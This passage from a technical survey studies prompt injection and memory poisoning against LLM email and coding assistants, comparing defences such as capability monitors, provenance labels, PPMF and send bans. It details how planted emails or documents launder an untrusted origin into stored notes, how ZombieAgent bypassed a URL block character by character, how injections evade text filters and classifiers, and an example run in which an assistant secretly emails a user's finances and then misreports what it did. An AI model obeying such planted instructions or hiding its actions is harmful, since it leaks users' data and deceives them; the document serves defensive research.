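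| The injected program runs | 4417 | 4417 | Nothing |
| The plan sends its reply | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |

The monitor sees only the plan's usual reply, sent with the usual tool to the usual person. Removing more of the tools an injection might call wouldn't help, because this injection calls none. The reference agent would send back the stranger's own words whatever the secret was, so the leak is due to the injection alone.

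Dongol repairs the agent by running the injected program on a copy of the memory and discarding the copy when the program ends. Dongol calls this a sandbox too, though it protects the plan's variables, not the computer. The email text is unchanged when the plan resumes, so the stranger gets back only what they wrote. For injected programs in general, the monitor must also refuse their calls and reads, as explained earlier. The repair still works if one injected program starts another.

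The formal model can discard these writes because it keeps injected steps separate from the plan's own. An ordinary agent loop can't, because the same language model produces both the summary Alice asked for and anything a stranger asked for. Software could approximate this separation by giving the language model only one place to put the result of each step, so that writing a summary could not also change a recipient or an earlier message.

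The result may still contain the secret. In another of Dongol's cases, a quarantined model reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, then writes a reply for the plan to send. The email makes the model quote the notes in the reply. Labels on the data stop this leak, but they also block an honest reply, because it is computed from the same notes.

Alice's monitor withdraws every outbound tool after an untrusted read, so it would stop Poisoned Variable. The attack matters for designs that leave a planned reply available, and it would also matter for Alice if the altered value survived into a later session, when her assistant has its outbound tools back.

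### Stopping leaks and stopping hijacks

An injection that makes an agent act without revealing anything is a hijack. Relative security, the test for leaks, does not detect hijacks, but relative integrity does. Relative integrity requires that anything a stranger can make the agent do is something the reference agent would also do, for the same user, after reading at least one text.

The exact definition compares runs. For a run r, let T(r) be the list of trusted inputs, such as the user's request. Let TE(r) be the list of trusted inputs and permitted tool calls together, in the order they happened. Suppose the agent has two runs with

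T(r₁) = T(r₂) and TE(r₁) ≠ TE(r₂)

The user gave the same inputs both times, so something else, normally the stranger's text, caused the agent to behave differently. The reference agent must then have one run that reproduces TE(r₁) and another that reproduces TE(r₂). As in the test for leaks, the reference agent may read different untrusted text.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead. An agent that obeys passes the test, because a plain invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have made the reference agent do the same. The instruction gave the attacker no new power, although Alice still lost her money. An agent that obeys an instruction to make a second payment fails the test, because the task involves only one.

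Order matters as well. Suppose an injection delays a payment until after Alice has told the agent to cancel it. The agent has received the same inputs and made the same payment as in an honest run, but a reference agent that respects cancellations would not pay at that point. A test that compared only the payments would miss this.

Dongol's verdicts show that a defence can stop one kind of harm and not the other:

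| Case | What the injection achieves | Relative security (leaks) | Relative integrity (hijacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed arguments | Fetches the one permitted page | Holds | Fails |
| AgentDojo banking | Makes a second payment | Holds | Fails |
| Copilot settings file | Opens a calculator | Holds | Fails |
| EchoLeak | Puts private data in an image address | Fails | Holds |
| Quarantined model without labels | Quotes private notes in a planned reply | Fails | Holds |

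In the allowed-arguments case, the agent may fetch only a newsletter's address. An injected request for the newsletter carries no secret, but Alice never asked for it, so the agent has followed a stranger's instructions. The agent passes the leak test only against the simple attacks that Dongol modelled. An attacker can extract a secret by making the newsletter request depend on that secret, as an earlier section explained.

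For AgentDojo banking, Dongol proves the failure by counting payments. The plan contains one payment and never repeats it, so the reference agent pays at most once, while the injected agent pays both the attacker and the bill. Withdrawing the payment tool after the bill arrives would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying Alice's bill. Allowing payments only to her known billers would block the attacker's account and still let the agent pay the bill, but it wouldn't stop an injection that pays a listed biller twice.

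The Copilot attack passes the leak test only because the modelled command opens a calculator. A command that uploaded the developer's files would have failed both tests. Passing the leak test is therefore weak evidence when an injection can run commands.

A note that Alice never requested fails the test for hijacks. But if she asked for a summary of her mail, the test accepts any text that the reference agent would have saved after reading some email. A stranger who gets a false statement or an instruction into that summary hasn't broken relative integrity, even if a later session acts on it.

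### A test for classifying writes

A designer can classify a write by asking who will read the file, what will execute it, whether it can alter the monitor and whether the user can undo it. The table applies these questions to four writes that look local:

| Write | Who reads it? | What executes it? | Can it alter the monitor? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | The user, and later sessions that open drafts | Nothing | No | Yes, until the user sends it |
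| Calendar entry | The user, any guests and anyone who shares the calendar | Nothing, but the calendar service notifies guests | No | Only if no outsider has seen it |
| Build script | Developers and later coding sessions | A build tool, on the user's computer or a server | Yes, if it runs outside the sandbox | Only before it runs |
| File in a synced folder | Everyone with access to the folder | Possibly a program on another device | Yes, if the folder holds settings | Often not, because copies remain |

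If any reader of the file is outside the trust boundary, the monitor should treat the write as an outbound call. If a program will execute the file, the write needs the same permission as running a command. The agent should lose access to any write that can alter the monitor no later than its first untrusted read. In doubtful cases, it helps to consider whether the user can undo the write.

The monitor can therefore allow the draft, as long as the mail program doesn't load outside images when the user opens the message. It can allow an entry on a private calendar with no guests, but should treat an entry with an outside guest as an outbound tool call. The build script should run only after a review or inside a sandbox that has no secrets and no network. For the synced folder, the monitor has to check both the members and the contents before deciding.

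Even the draft and the private calendar entry aren't entirely safe, because a later session of the agent can also read them. This may happen before the user notices that something is wrong and deletes them.

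## How stored notes hide an untrusted origin

Alice's assistant saves notes so that later sessions can read them. If a stranger's email has influenced a note, a later session can read the stranger's instruction from Alice's own storage when the outbound tools are available again. The capability monitor doesn't prevent this, even if it applies its rules correctly to every request.

### One email, two sessions

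On Monday, Alice asks her assistant to summarise the day's mail and save the summary as a note. One message comes from a stranger, who writes as if Alice had already agreed to have her account number sent to a certain address whenever she deals with an invoice. The stranger doesn't ask the assistant to send anything now. The assistant includes the arrangement in the note as something to remember.

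On Thursday, Alice asks the assistant to check her notes and then email a supplier to say that an invoice has been paid. The software has loaded her account number from her profile, as it does in every session.

| Day | Event | Monitor's decision | Outbound tools afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Session starts | None needed | Available |
| Monday | read_inbox | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| Monday | write_note, with the summary | Allowed as a local write | Withdrawn |
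| Thursday | New session starts with an empty context | None needed | Available |
| Thursday | read_note | Allowed | Available |
| Thursday | send_email to the supplier | Allowed | Available |
| Thursday | send_email to the stranger's address, with the account number | Allowed | Available |

The monitor followed its three rules in every decision. On Monday it withdrew the outbound tools as soon as the assistant read the inbox, and returned them only after the software had emptied the context. Nothing left the trust boundary. On Thursday the assistant read no source that strangers can write to, because the stranger has no access to Alice's storage. The stranger's words were in that storage because the assistant, which has access, had written them there.

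In Stale Loop, the earlier case where tools were returned too soon, a fresh session solved the problem. In Alice's case, the email is gone by Thursday, but a sentence the assistant wrote about it remains in her notes. Her notes therefore break the assumption of fresh sessions that Dongol's fence theorem relies on.

The two label rules fail in the same way if the storage keeps no labels. On Monday the context was untrusted, so the note should have been labeled untrusted too. But the software saved it as plain text and on Thursday returned it as Alice's own data. The context's label was then (T, {Alice}), and the rules allow a trusted context to send her data to someone new.

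The delay can be much longer than three days. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that takes notes on a web page containing an instruction about backups. Weeks later, when the user mentions backups, the agent recalls its note and sends the company's customer list to the attacker. Piet and colleagues' Trojan Hippo attacks follow the same pattern.

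### What counts as provenance laundering

Provenance laundering occurs when untrusted content enters storage, loses the record of its origin and is later treated as trusted. Singh and Singhal (April 2026) used the term for outside content that an agent later gives undue authority. Alice's note gained that authority between Monday and Thursday, although nobody had decided to trust it.

Memory poisoning is a broader term for any attack that puts harmful content into an agent's memory so that it distorts later behaviour. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) collects 1,227 test cases covering four types of attack. A poisoned memory need not be laundered. If the assistant had saved the stranger's email word for word, with the sender's address and an untrusted label, the note would still be dangerous to read, but the monitor could have withdrawn the outbound tools when the assistant opened it.

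Laundering is a different problem from recording a false fact. If a supplier's email gives the wrong opening hours and the note records them as the supplier's claim, the hours are wrong but the source is correct. Laundering can also happen to a true statement. The stranger's address in Alice's note may be real, but the note is wrong about who wanted the account number sent there.

An injected instruction can stay in storage for months and still carry its untrusted label, so persistence alone does not launder it. Laundering can also happen even if the original instruction does not survive. The assistant may have rewritten it as a description of Alice's habits, which contains no command for a filter to find.

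### Where the mark disappears

Summarising is the most common way for a note to lose the mark of its untrusted origin. When the agent turns ten messages into one paragraph, a reader can no longer tell which sentence came from whom. Louck calls this self-summarisation and observes that it also breaks any record linking the note to the page or email behind it, because the note now appears to be the agent's own work.

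A note's wording can make matters worse by attributing its content to a false source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow during future set-up tasks. The model that writes the agent's memory records this as the user's workflow. In a later session, the agent finds what looks like the user's established habit, and following such habits is one of the main reasons for giving an agent memory.

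Some products load saved memories into the context at the start of every conversation, alongside the developer's instructions. A stranger's text gains authority when it moves from a tool's output into one of these memories. It can also escape a monitor that watches only tool calls if the software loads the memory itself, because the model never calls read_note. The AGENTS.md files that coding agents load automatically carry the same risk.

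A trusted tool can also hide an untrusted origin. An internal search tool may be authentic and work correctly, yet return a support ticket that a customer wrote. Louck calls this a trusted-tool echo. Xu and colleagues deal with it by separating the tool's identity from the content it returns. Their software may trust that the answer came from the search tool, but it trusts the ticket no more than it trusts the customer who wrote it.

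Louck adds a method in which an attacker plants several untrusted messages that agree with one another, and the agent takes the agreement as confirmation. A summary such as "several sources give this address" records that there were several sources but not that one person could have written them all.

### Measuring laundering across two tasks

Xu and colleagues tested how often this happens by splitting each attack into two tasks. In Task A, an agent receives outside content and a model condenses it into a long-term memory. In Task B, the agent retrieves that memory while doing something else and may take a high-risk action, such as sending an email or making a purchase. An attack succeeds if the agent takes such an action based only on outside content, without the user requesting or confirming it.

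Six models wrote memories for two sets of cases, one with 30 synthetic attacks and the other with 96 attacks built on AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office tools. The results recorded for each case were the attack success rate, which counts the unauthorised actions in Task B, and the laundering rate, which counts the memories that present outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation.

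| Model that wrote the memory | Synthetic: laundered | Synthetic: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7% | 26.7% | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 5.2% |

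The AgentDojo columns are the most informative because most of these attacks failed, yet at least 95.8% of the memories misrepresented where their content came from. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate might conclude that Mistral-7B writes safe memories.

When Xu and colleagues stored the original text without condensing it, every attack succeeded, but the laundering rate was zero with Mistral-7B, the model for which they report that figure. Storing the raw text can therefore be more dangerous in practice than condensing it, although it leaves the source visible to a monitor that is able to use that information.

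The low success rates on AgentDojo may partly reflect poor notes. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B and no defence, the agent also carried out only one of 24 actions the user had confirmed. The memories probably lacked details needed for any action, and a model better at writing memories would keep more of them. Xu and colleagues also built 1,046 scenarios from AgentDojo runs by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, and every attack in them succeeded when there was no defence.

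The memory writers had instructions to write helpful memories but none to keep track of sources, so the laundering rates show what happens by default. A second prompt included instructions to add readable notes on where the content came from. Without further protection, these notes didn't reduce the attacks, and the agent could still act on a memory labeled as coming from outside. On the synthetic cases, the success rate rose from 86.7% to 96.7% with Qwen2.5-3B and stayed at 100% with Llama3-8B.

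All of these models are old, and most are small. Louck tested eight larger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with attacks that used self-summarisation, trusted-tool echoes and false corroboration. Without a defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded. These eight models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result makes it unlikely that laundering works only on small models.

### Why text filters fail

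A filter that reads the stored memory can detect little, because the rewriting has removed what it looks for. Xu and colleagues tested a prompt filter that searched memories for phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. On the synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-14B, the filter left the attack success rate unchanged at 93.3%.

A broader content filter blocked memories that mentioned web addresses, payments, passwords and similar subjects. It reduced the rate to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. It stopped none of the attacks in a second synthetic set, which was written to avoid obvious wording. On 726 scenarios converted from recorded AgentDojo runs, it let through 51.8% of the attacks and blocked 22.7% of the legitimate actions.

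Xu and colleagues also ran 20 attacks and five legitimate tasks against a local web server. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something on the server, such as posting a review or deleting a file. Without a defence, all 20 attacks succeeded. The content filter stopped 14 of them but also blocked all five legitimate tasks.

These filters were lists of words and patterns, so their failure is weak evidence that better detectors would fail too. Louck's test provides stronger evidence because it used a language model, which scored each stored item for maliciousness from 0 to 100. The software blocked items above a threshold. Louck tried different thresholds on 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action still let through 25.9% of the attacks. The only threshold that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate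 action.

A note with an instruction to send invoices to a new address may record a real change of accountant or something a stranger made up, and the wording can be identical in both cases. No detector can reliably recover the note's origin from its text. When Xu and colleagues had a model infer the source from a note's wording, a strict version blocked every legitimate action, while a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through.

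### No more authority than the weakest source

Xu and colleagues propose a rule they call source-authority non-amplification. Rewriting may preserve information, but it must not increase the authority of whoever supplied it. For a claim in a memory,

authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(s) : s is a source supporting the claim }

The levels of authority run in this order:

unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user confirmed < system

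Suppose Alice's note contains her own statement that she pays suppliers on Fridays and the stranger's claim about her account number. Labeling them separately gives Alice's statement the authority of user history and the stranger's claim only that of external content. This is more precise than a join, which would give the whole note one label. A claim that rests on both Alice's words and the stranger's gets the lower level of authority. Only a recorded decision to trust that claim, tied to a particular user, target, kind of action and scope, can raise its level.

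The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) stores each memory with its source, trust level and history of changes. Trusted software fills in these fields based on the channel the content came through. The model writes the text but can't alter the fields, so including "user-confirmed" in the text doesn't raise the memory's trust level.

When the agent requests a tool call, PPMF finds the memories that support it. It first looks for explicit references to memories, then compares arguments such as accounts, files and addresses with the stored records. If several memories match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. An unrelated memory that Alice has confirmed can't make the stranger's address trusted. If PPMF finds no clear match, it takes all the retrieved memories into account, which usually means refusing a risky call.

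It then compares the result with the risk of the call:

| Type of call | Examples | Minimum authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, retrieve, inspect a page | External |
| Navigate | Open a saved workflow or an account page | User history |
| External effect | Post, send an email, delete a file | User confirmed |
| Purchase | Check out, book, pay | User confirmed |
| Credential change | Change a password or secret | User confirmed |

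On Thursday, PPMF would trace the address in the second email to the stranger's claim, which has only external authority. It would refuse the email unless Alice confirmed it. The assistant could still use the rest of the note.

The first row allows data theft, though. External content may authorise reading, which includes inspecting a web page, but fetch_url can send out Alice's account number in the address it requests. To prevent leaks as well as unwanted actions, the designer would have to put web requests to outside servers in the third row. Xu and colleagues measured unauthorised actions, so their tests would not have revealed this leak.

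PPMF allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions in any test with intact records. From the 629 attacks converted from recorded AgentDojo runs, Xu and colleagues calculate that the true rate of such actions getting through in similar cases is unlikely to exceed 0.5%. Because PPMF's rule forbids the actions that count as successful attacks, this result confirms that the software follows its rule. The effect on legitimate work is less predictable, but PPMF allowed all the confirmed actions in the main comparisons and added about 0.15 milliseconds per decision in a test with stored memories.

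One of those comparisons makes PPMF look more effective than it is. On AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-14B, confirmed actions rose from one of 24 without a defence to all 24 with PPMF. A gate that only refuses calls can't make an agent complete more tasks. PPMF also used differently written memories, which probably explain most of the improvement.

### What happens when the records are wrong

Under PPMF, protection depends on the records attached to a memory rather than on the memory's text. PPMF gives content from an unknown source the lowest trust, so missing records make the agent less useful but not less safe. When Xu and colleagues deleted the source from 20% of the records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went ahead fell to 81.4%.

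False records are more serious. Forging confirmations in 10% of cases let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and marking 10% of risky calls as read-only let 11.2% succeed. Attacks therefore succeed about as often as someone can corrupt these records. Mislabelling 10% of external sources as user history let no attacks through, because actions with outside effects still require confirmation.

Retrieval can also fail without any attacker. Xu and colleagues added 20 distracting memories to each case and had the agent retrieve ten. The record of the user's confirmation was often not among them, and 20.6% of legitimate actions were refused. Retrieving 20 memories instead reduced that to 1%. An agent with years of notes would search a much larger collection, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would need to ask the user to confirm again.

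The guarantee doesn't cover a user who is tricked into giving a real confirmation, or several low-risk actions that cause harm in combination. It also depends on every program that copies a memory also copying the record of its origin, which signed histories and other label systems try to ensure.

### Documents that several agents share

Alice's notes have one reader, but companies often give several agents a shared document store. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied such a store in a simulated reporting system. One agent retrieves company policies, a second summarises them and a third writes a report. All three use ChromaDB, a database that finds documents by similarity of meaning, and the system saves their output there for later sessions.

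Ahad and colleagues describe an attack they call the Trust Laundering Chain. An attacker uploads one document that imitates a company policy, and the database stores it without a label showing its origin. In later sessions, agents retrieve the document as company guidance and include customer or patient identifiers that real policy keeps out of reports. This is a policy violation inside the company, but the identifiers would also reach outsiders if the company published the report.

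The study used 70 such documents. Of these, 65 changed the agents' behaviour and passed two safety classifiers at every stage, including one trained to detect memory poisoning. In 59 of those 65 cases, the main model's reasoning cited the document as authority for including the identifier. WildGuard flagged 14% of the documents on arrival and 30% of the final outputs, and LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the outputs. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that all four classifiers in the study detected nothing. Still, 54 of the 70 documents changed the agents' behaviour without any of the four classifiers flagging anything.

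The test most relevant to Alice used FIDES, a label system built by Costa and colleagues. Ahad and colleagues kept its labels only in the memory of the running session and tested 110 pairs of sessions. In 101 pairs, the label was gone by the second session, and the attack then succeeded every time. Within the first session, FIDES blocked 99 of the 101 attacks. Alice's Monday and Thursday follow the same pattern. FIDES was designed for single sessions, so the attacks succeeded because session labels were used to protect a permanent store.

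Saving the label with the document helped. When the software also removed instructions about which fields to include from documents labelled as external, it blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. But the removal relied on text patterns, which an attacker could avoid by rewording the instructions. Ahad and colleagues identify a second weakness: whenever an agent summarises a labelled document, the system may save the summary as internal material, without the external label.

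### Blaming the model, and restarting it

Lost provenance also misleads anyone who later investigates the leak. Alice would find that her assistant had sent her account number to an unknown address after reading her own note. Thursday's log contains no link to Monday's email, so she would naturally suspect a fault in the model.

Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They tested three automated methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure on 64 cases of confirmed harm. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's summary includes only the first result, but the other two would not have reliably led an investigator to the document either. If a company retrained the model, the document would remain in place, and the agent would retrieve it again in the next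 session.

Singh and Singhal tested the usual response to a security incident, which is to patch the vulnerable component, change the passwords and restart the agent. The unauthorised behaviour continued after all three steps and stopped only when they purged the memory. They recommend requiring this purge. Without provenance, though, an investigator can't tell which notes to delete. Alice might have to delete every note written since the stranger's email, including later notes that drew on the first one.

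### Summaries that pass a detector

Laundering can happen even when no instruction or claim survives in the stored note. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that a summary can pass on a conversation's toxic tone after losing the words that made it obvious. They call this memory laundering. The term overlaps with provenance laundering, but it refers to the loss of visible toxicity, whatever the source.

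Wang and colleagues simulated pairs of discussion threads in which several agents replied in turn. The first agent was told to be hostile in one thread and constructive in the other, while the later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. A model kept a running summary of each thread, and each later agent read the summary and the message it was answering. The researchers ran 200 pairs and scored the text with Detoxify, a program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

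Every summary scored below 0.5, the threshold for toxic text. The average was 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. To measure what the detector missed, they compared the messages that followed these apparently clean summaries:

gap = average toxicity after a hostile start − average toxicity after a constructive start

The averages were 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140. Part of this gap came from the message the agent was answering, which it could read along with the summary. When agents saw only the summary, most of the gap remained, at 0.097. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 before any defence.

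Removing or rewriting toxic messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0006 or less. Rewriting a finished summary to make it less toxic reduced the gap only to 0.086, because the summary contains little that the detector can flag.

This experiment measured rudeness in invented discussions and did not involve tools or secrets, so it applies only indirectly to Alice. It suggests that checking her notes after the assistant writes them is a weak safeguard, and that the software should act while it still has the original email and its sender. If a message is toxic, the software can remove the offending words. A polite email with a false arrangement has no such words, so the software has to save the email's origin instead.

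### Attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

Ahad and colleagues cite a February 2026 finding by Microsoft's Defender team that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant memories in publicly used assistants over 60 days.

The best-known early demonstration is SpAIware, the 2024 attack that Dongol models, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send out each new message through an image URL. Johann Rehberger first reported only that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI treated this as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw. After Rehberger showed that a planted memory could also steal data, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT app for macOS in September 2024 to block that route, but a hostile page could still plant a memory.

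In February 2025 Rehberger used an untrusted document to plant false memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini tended not to use its memory tool while processing such a document, so the document contained instructions to save the false details later, if the user replied with an ordinary word such as "yes". The reply made the request look like the user's own, and Gemini recorded that its user was 102 years old. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini notified users when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete it.

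That demonstration changed what Gemini remembered but did not steal anything. ZombieAgent, which the security company Radware published in January 2026, both planted a memory in ChatGPT and stole data from it. A file shared by the attacker made ChatGPT save two standing instructions. Whenever the user wrote a message, ChatGPT was to look for an email from the attacker and follow it. It was also to record any sensitive information the user revealed. The attacker could then change the agent's orders by sending a new email.

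OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses from private data. Radware got round this by supplying a ready-made address for each character and having ChatGPT open these in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed the reported flaws on 16 December 2025, before Radware published them.

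## Blocking the note or blocking the send: a measured comparison

Alice's assistant leaked her account number because the monitor let it save Monday's note and then treated the note as trusted on Thursday. The monitor could have blocked the note, or allowed it with a label and blocked outgoing email once the assistant read it back. Piet and colleagues compared these two rules in *Trojan Hippo* (May 2026), using an email assistant much like Alice's.

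### One email, then a long wait

The attacker in the study can only send the user an email. They choose its sender name, subject and text, but can't touch the assistant's memory, its instructions or the user's requests. They know how the assistant works, including its tools and its kind of memory. The assistant has two tools for reading the inbox and three that can get data out by sending, replying to or forwarding email.

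In one example run, a stranger sends an email disguised as an update to the assistant's capabilities, which describes a practice of emailing the user's financial questions to a certain address. The user asks the assistant to print the unread mail word for word, so the stranger's text becomes part of the assistant's own reply, and the memory saves it. Many sessions later, the user asks for help presenting a company's finances and mentions its remaining cash. The assistant emails the whole message to the attacker, then tells the user that it has logged the enquiry under standard compliance procedures and gives some sensible advice about revenue.

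The attacker doesn't need to know any secrets when writing the email, because the stolen data is whatever the user says later. Piet and colleagues used five sensitive topics as triggers: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity. The assistant handled up to 100 harmless sessions between the email and the trigger.

They tested four kinds of memory, along with a control that had none:

| Memory | What it stores | What the model receives later |
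|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The whole conversation history | As much of the recent history as fits in the context |
| Retrieval | The history, cut into pieces of 512 characters | The eight pieces that best match the user's message |
| Explicit list | Entries that the assistant saves with a memory tool | The whole list |
| Mem0 | Short facts that a second language model extracts from each exchange | The ten facts that best match the user's message |

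Mem0 is a widely used open-source memory program. It also compares new facts with old ones, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions.

### Searching for emails that work

Piet and colleagues searched for effective emails automatically instead of relying on a fixed set of attacks. A language model rewrote a candidate email. The software then ran the assistant with the new version and checked whether data had leaked, and another model scored the attempt from 1 to 10. The search saved a varied collection of promising emails and kept rewriting them. Piet and colleagues repeated the search for each topic, kind of memory and defence, then tried the best email on four new cases with different details.

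This table gives the attack success rate after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails optimised for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Retrieval | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The attack on Gemini was about as successful after 100 sessions as it was immediately. The order of the harmless sessions mattered more. When Piet and colleagues shuffled them 20 times with the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time in 14 of the shuffles and much less often in the other six.

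The individual percentages are imprecise. Piet and colleagues describe each one as an average over 60 runs, but every published rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each were calculated from 20 outcomes. GPT-5-mini's 15% with the explicit list comes entirely from the tax topic, where three of the four cases succeeded.

### Four ways to interrupt it

The attack needs the memory to store the attacker's text, a later session to recall it and the assistant to send something out. Each defence interrupts one of these steps:

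- **User messages only.** The memory stores what the user writes and ignores the assistant's replies and the results of its tools. This doesn't work with the explicit list, because there the assistant decides what to save.
- **Write ban.** Once the assistant has read the inbox, the software saves nothing to memory for the rest of the session.
- **Short entries.** The software cuts each entry to 80 characters, so that the trigger and the instruction are unlikely to survive together. The sliding window has no separate entries to cut.
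- **Labelled send ban.** The software labels each entry as tainted or untainted and blocks all sending in a session that recalls a tainted one.

The labelled send ban has four rules:

1. Every session starts untainted.
2. A session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or recalls a tainted entry, and it stays tainted until it ends.
3. A new entry permanently takes the label that its session has at the time.
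4. The software refuses every call to a sending tool while the session is tainted.

Alice's capability monitor already withdraws her outbound tools after the assistant reads the inbox. The new parts are the labels on entries and the rule that recalling a tainted entry taints the session. With these, the assistant could still save Monday's summary, but reading it back on Thursday would block the email to the supplier as well as the one to the stranger. Under a write ban, the assistant would have no summary to read on Thursday, and the supplier would get the email.

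Piet and colleagues prove by contradiction that the labelled send ban stops the two-session attack:

1. Suppose the attacker's stored text makes the assistant send data in a later session. By rule 4, that session was untainted at the time.
2. The text was in the context, so the assistant had recalled the entry that contained it.
3. The software saved that entry after the assistant had read the attacker's email. The earlier session was therefore tainted, and so was the entry.
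4. Recalling a tainted entry makes the later session tainted, which contradicts step 1.

The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds however persuasive the email is. Piet and colleagues call the result non-interference, a term that usually refers to a comparison between runs, as in Dongol's test for leaks. They prove the simpler property that the assistant never sends anything after recalling a tainted entry. That is enough here because an outsider can observe only the email it sends.

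The proof assumes that labels survive every change to the memory. Piet and colleagues exclude cases where an agent puts tainted content into an untainted entry. Mem0 could do this by accident. If it merges a new fact from an untainted session with an old, tainted one, the result might be labeled untainted unless the software also checks the old fact's label.

### Why the send ban reached zero

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the harder model to protect. These are its attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions:

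| Memory | No defence | User messages only | Write ban | Short entries | Labelled send ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 5% | 0% | Not applicable | 0% |
| Retrieval | 85% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | Not applicable | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0% |

Short entries made no difference with the explicit list, because the search found emails short enough to fit. With GPT-5-mini, attacks got past only one defence, short entries in the retrieval memory, where 15% of them succeeded.

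Only the labelled send ban reached 0% in every case, but the write ban came too close to tell the two apart from these results alone. Each of the write ban's 5% rates is one success in 20, and even no successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The proof is a better reason than these results to expect zero from the send ban.

The write ban should have kept the email out of memory, but at least one attack still got past it, probably because the email was still in the inbox. One attack also succeeded against Gemini with no memory, so stored text can't explain every leak. An assistant that searches the mail while helping with a sensitive question can read the attacker's instructions again, and the write ban doesn't stop it from sending. Under the labelled send ban, searching the mail taints the session.

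Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, observed this kind of detour. The attacker had planted a false compliance rule in a company's document store, and the agent saved it to memory. Leong then removed the tool for recalling saved facts, which stopped the attack on eight of nine locally run models. But three models on Amazon's cloud service went back to the document store, found the original rule and sent data to the attacker in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs.

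The write ban has a larger gap, which is that it doesn't restrict sending at all. The benchmark doesn't measure this gap because its attack waits for a later session. If Alice's assistant had only a write ban, a stranger's email could make it send her account number on Monday, just after reading the message. The write ban can therefore supplement a rule about sending but can't replace one.

### The same average, different failures

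Piet and colleagues measured the cost of each defence with seven types of ordinary task. With retrieval memory and no attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed these shares:

| Type of task | Example | No defence | Write ban | Labelled send ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | A manager's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after about a million tokens of other text | A team's time zone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
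| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | A plant for the garden | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reply to an email using a fact from an earlier, untainted session | Hours spent studying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Save a fact in a session that has read the inbox | The budget for an event | 100% | **0%** | 100% |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | Accepting a meeting | 100% | 100% | **0%** |
| Reply using a fact saved in a session that had read the inbox | A consulting rate | 95% | **0%** | **0%** |
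| **Mean** | | **99%** | **71%** | **71%** |

The two means are equal because each rule reduces two types of task to zero and leaves the other five unchanged. Both rules break the last type, the write ban because the assistant never saved the consulting rate, and the send ban because it can't send the reply. With the explicit list, the means are 54% for the write ban and 51% for the send ban. The assistant saved facts less reliably there even without a defence, at 80%, so the write ban lowered the mean by less.

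Piet and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, which for seven success rates u₁ to u₇ is

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

As any one rate approaches zero, its term in the denominator grows without limit and H falls to zero, however high the other six are. H therefore exposes a defence that makes one kind of work impossible, which an ordinary mean can hide. But H can't distinguish a defence that breaks two types of task from one that breaks all seven, and both the write ban and the send ban score zero.

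Storing only the user's messages looks like the best compromise in these tests. With retrieval memory, Gemini's mean was 89%, and its only large loss was in recalling the assistant's own suggestions. But the tests overstate how well this rule works. The rule had no effect on saving a fact after reading the inbox, so the facts in that test must have come from the user's own messages. Alice wants a summary of what other people wrote to her, and this rule would discard that summary.

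The send ban is also stricter than necessary because it applies to every recipient. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user opens an invitation and dictates a short acceptance for the sender. A rule about recipients, like the one in FIDES, could allow some such replies, but Piet and colleagues did not test one.

If Alice added a write ban to her existing monitor, the assistant could neither reply nor save anything after reading her mail. Labels would let it keep saving notes, and would add a further restriction only when a session recalled a tainted note and then needed to send something.

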